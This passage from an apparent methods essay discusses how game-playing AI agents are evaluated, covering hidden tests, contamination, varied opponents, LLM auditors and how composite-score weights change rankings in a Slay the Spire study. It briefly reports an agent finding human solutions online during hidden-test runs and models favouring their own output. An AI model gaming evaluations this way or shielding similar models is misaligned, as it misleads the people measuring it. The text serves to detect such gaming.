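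Keeping a metric out of training removes the most direct pressure on it. In *SpecBench*, the hidden tests revealed gaps that the visible ones couldn't. Secrecy is hard to maintain, though. METR never showed its agent the tests, but in several runs the agent found the human solution on GitHub, and METR had to exclude them. Bean and colleagues warn that a popular benchmark can also lose value without any cheating. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had got into their training data. A hidden metric therefore needs replacing from time to time, and outsiders can't fully check it while it stays hidden.

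Varied opponents matter wherever other agents are part of the task, as the 2022 Neural MMO competition showed. Testing against them takes more computing time (that competition ran about 1,000 matches for each submission), and results from different years are comparable only if some opponents stay the same. Varied opponents are also a weaker test than a deliberate attack like the one on KataGo. Testing each agent against copies of itself may be enough to rank agents that differ widely in skill, as it was for the six policies in 2023.

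Watching samples of play has exposed failures that no score revealed, including most of the exploits in the case reports, but it takes a lot of time. Watching 60 randomly chosen ten-minute episodes takes ten hours for a single agent. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that their grading takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

Language models can help detect attempts to game an evaluation. In *Automating ML for Science*, an auditing agent inspects every run for such attempts, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human judgement. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An auditor with the same preference might overlook the faults of a similar model, so the check is worthwhile.

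When a metric is calibrated on human games, as *BALROG* does for NetHack, a score may not mean the same thing for an agent as it does for a person.

### Changing the weights

Any composite score depends on weights that someone chose, and an evaluator can check whether the ranking holds under different weights using the results of games already played. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AgenticSTS* with Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player climbs 48 floors and must beat three bosses.

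They tested whether different kinds of written memory help a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to play. A game's score is

s = 100 for a win, and otherwise floor + (52/3) × bosses beaten.

A player who loses on floor 40 after beating two bosses scores 40 + 34.7 = 74.7. To check their comparisons, Cheng and colleagues varied the weight of 52/3 per boss by 10% in either direction. They reported the number of wins separately. The last two columns below are recalculated from their published averages.

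| Condition | Wins in 10 games | Score | Score with bosses worth 10% less | Score with a win worth 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 3 | 70.4 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| Fuller prompt only | 4 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 73.6 |
| Hand-written skills | 6 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Template skills | 6 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 89.3 |
| Skills and notes on past games | 6 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 88.1 |

The condition without a scaffold scores 0.8 points higher than the fuller prompt but wins one game fewer. The formula gives one point per floor and 52/3 points per boss, with no separate bonus for winning. A win ends on floor 48 after three bosses, so it scores exactly 100 (48 + 3 × 52/3). Both conditions beat 18 bosses in total, but the one without a scaffold got 0.8 floors further on average, which accounts for its higher score.

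All five conditions keep their order when the weight for bosses changes by 10% in either direction. But the first two swap places if a boss is worth about 16% less and a win still counts as 100. They also swap if the boss weight stays the same and a win counts as 110, a 10% increase in a value that Cheng and colleagues left fixed. A report that a ranking stayed the same after a 10% change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights changed. Stating how far each weight can move before the order changes would be more informative.

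The advantage of the three conditions with skills is much less sensitive to the weights. With wins fixed at 100, the boss weight would have to be about 2.7 times as large before any of them fell behind a condition without skills. But this advantage could still be due to chance. With ten games per condition, three wins are compatible with a true win rate between 11% and 60%, and six wins with one between 31% and 83%. Changing the weights only tests the formula, so more games are needed to show whether the difference is real.

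The separate win rates show which of the first two conditions won more often, but they can't distinguish between conditions with no wins. Cheng and colleagues also gave the skills and notes to two other models, Qwen and DeepSeek, each of which lost all five games with them and all five without. With the skills and notes, Qwen's average composite score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Only the composite score could detect these changes, although with five games per condition they are very uncertain.

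Evaluators of the best models may no longer need to award points for floors or bosses in Slay the Spire. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models, which could barely beat the game a few months earlier, now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. If a model's true win rate is 20%, 100 games are enough to measure it with a standard error of four percentage points.
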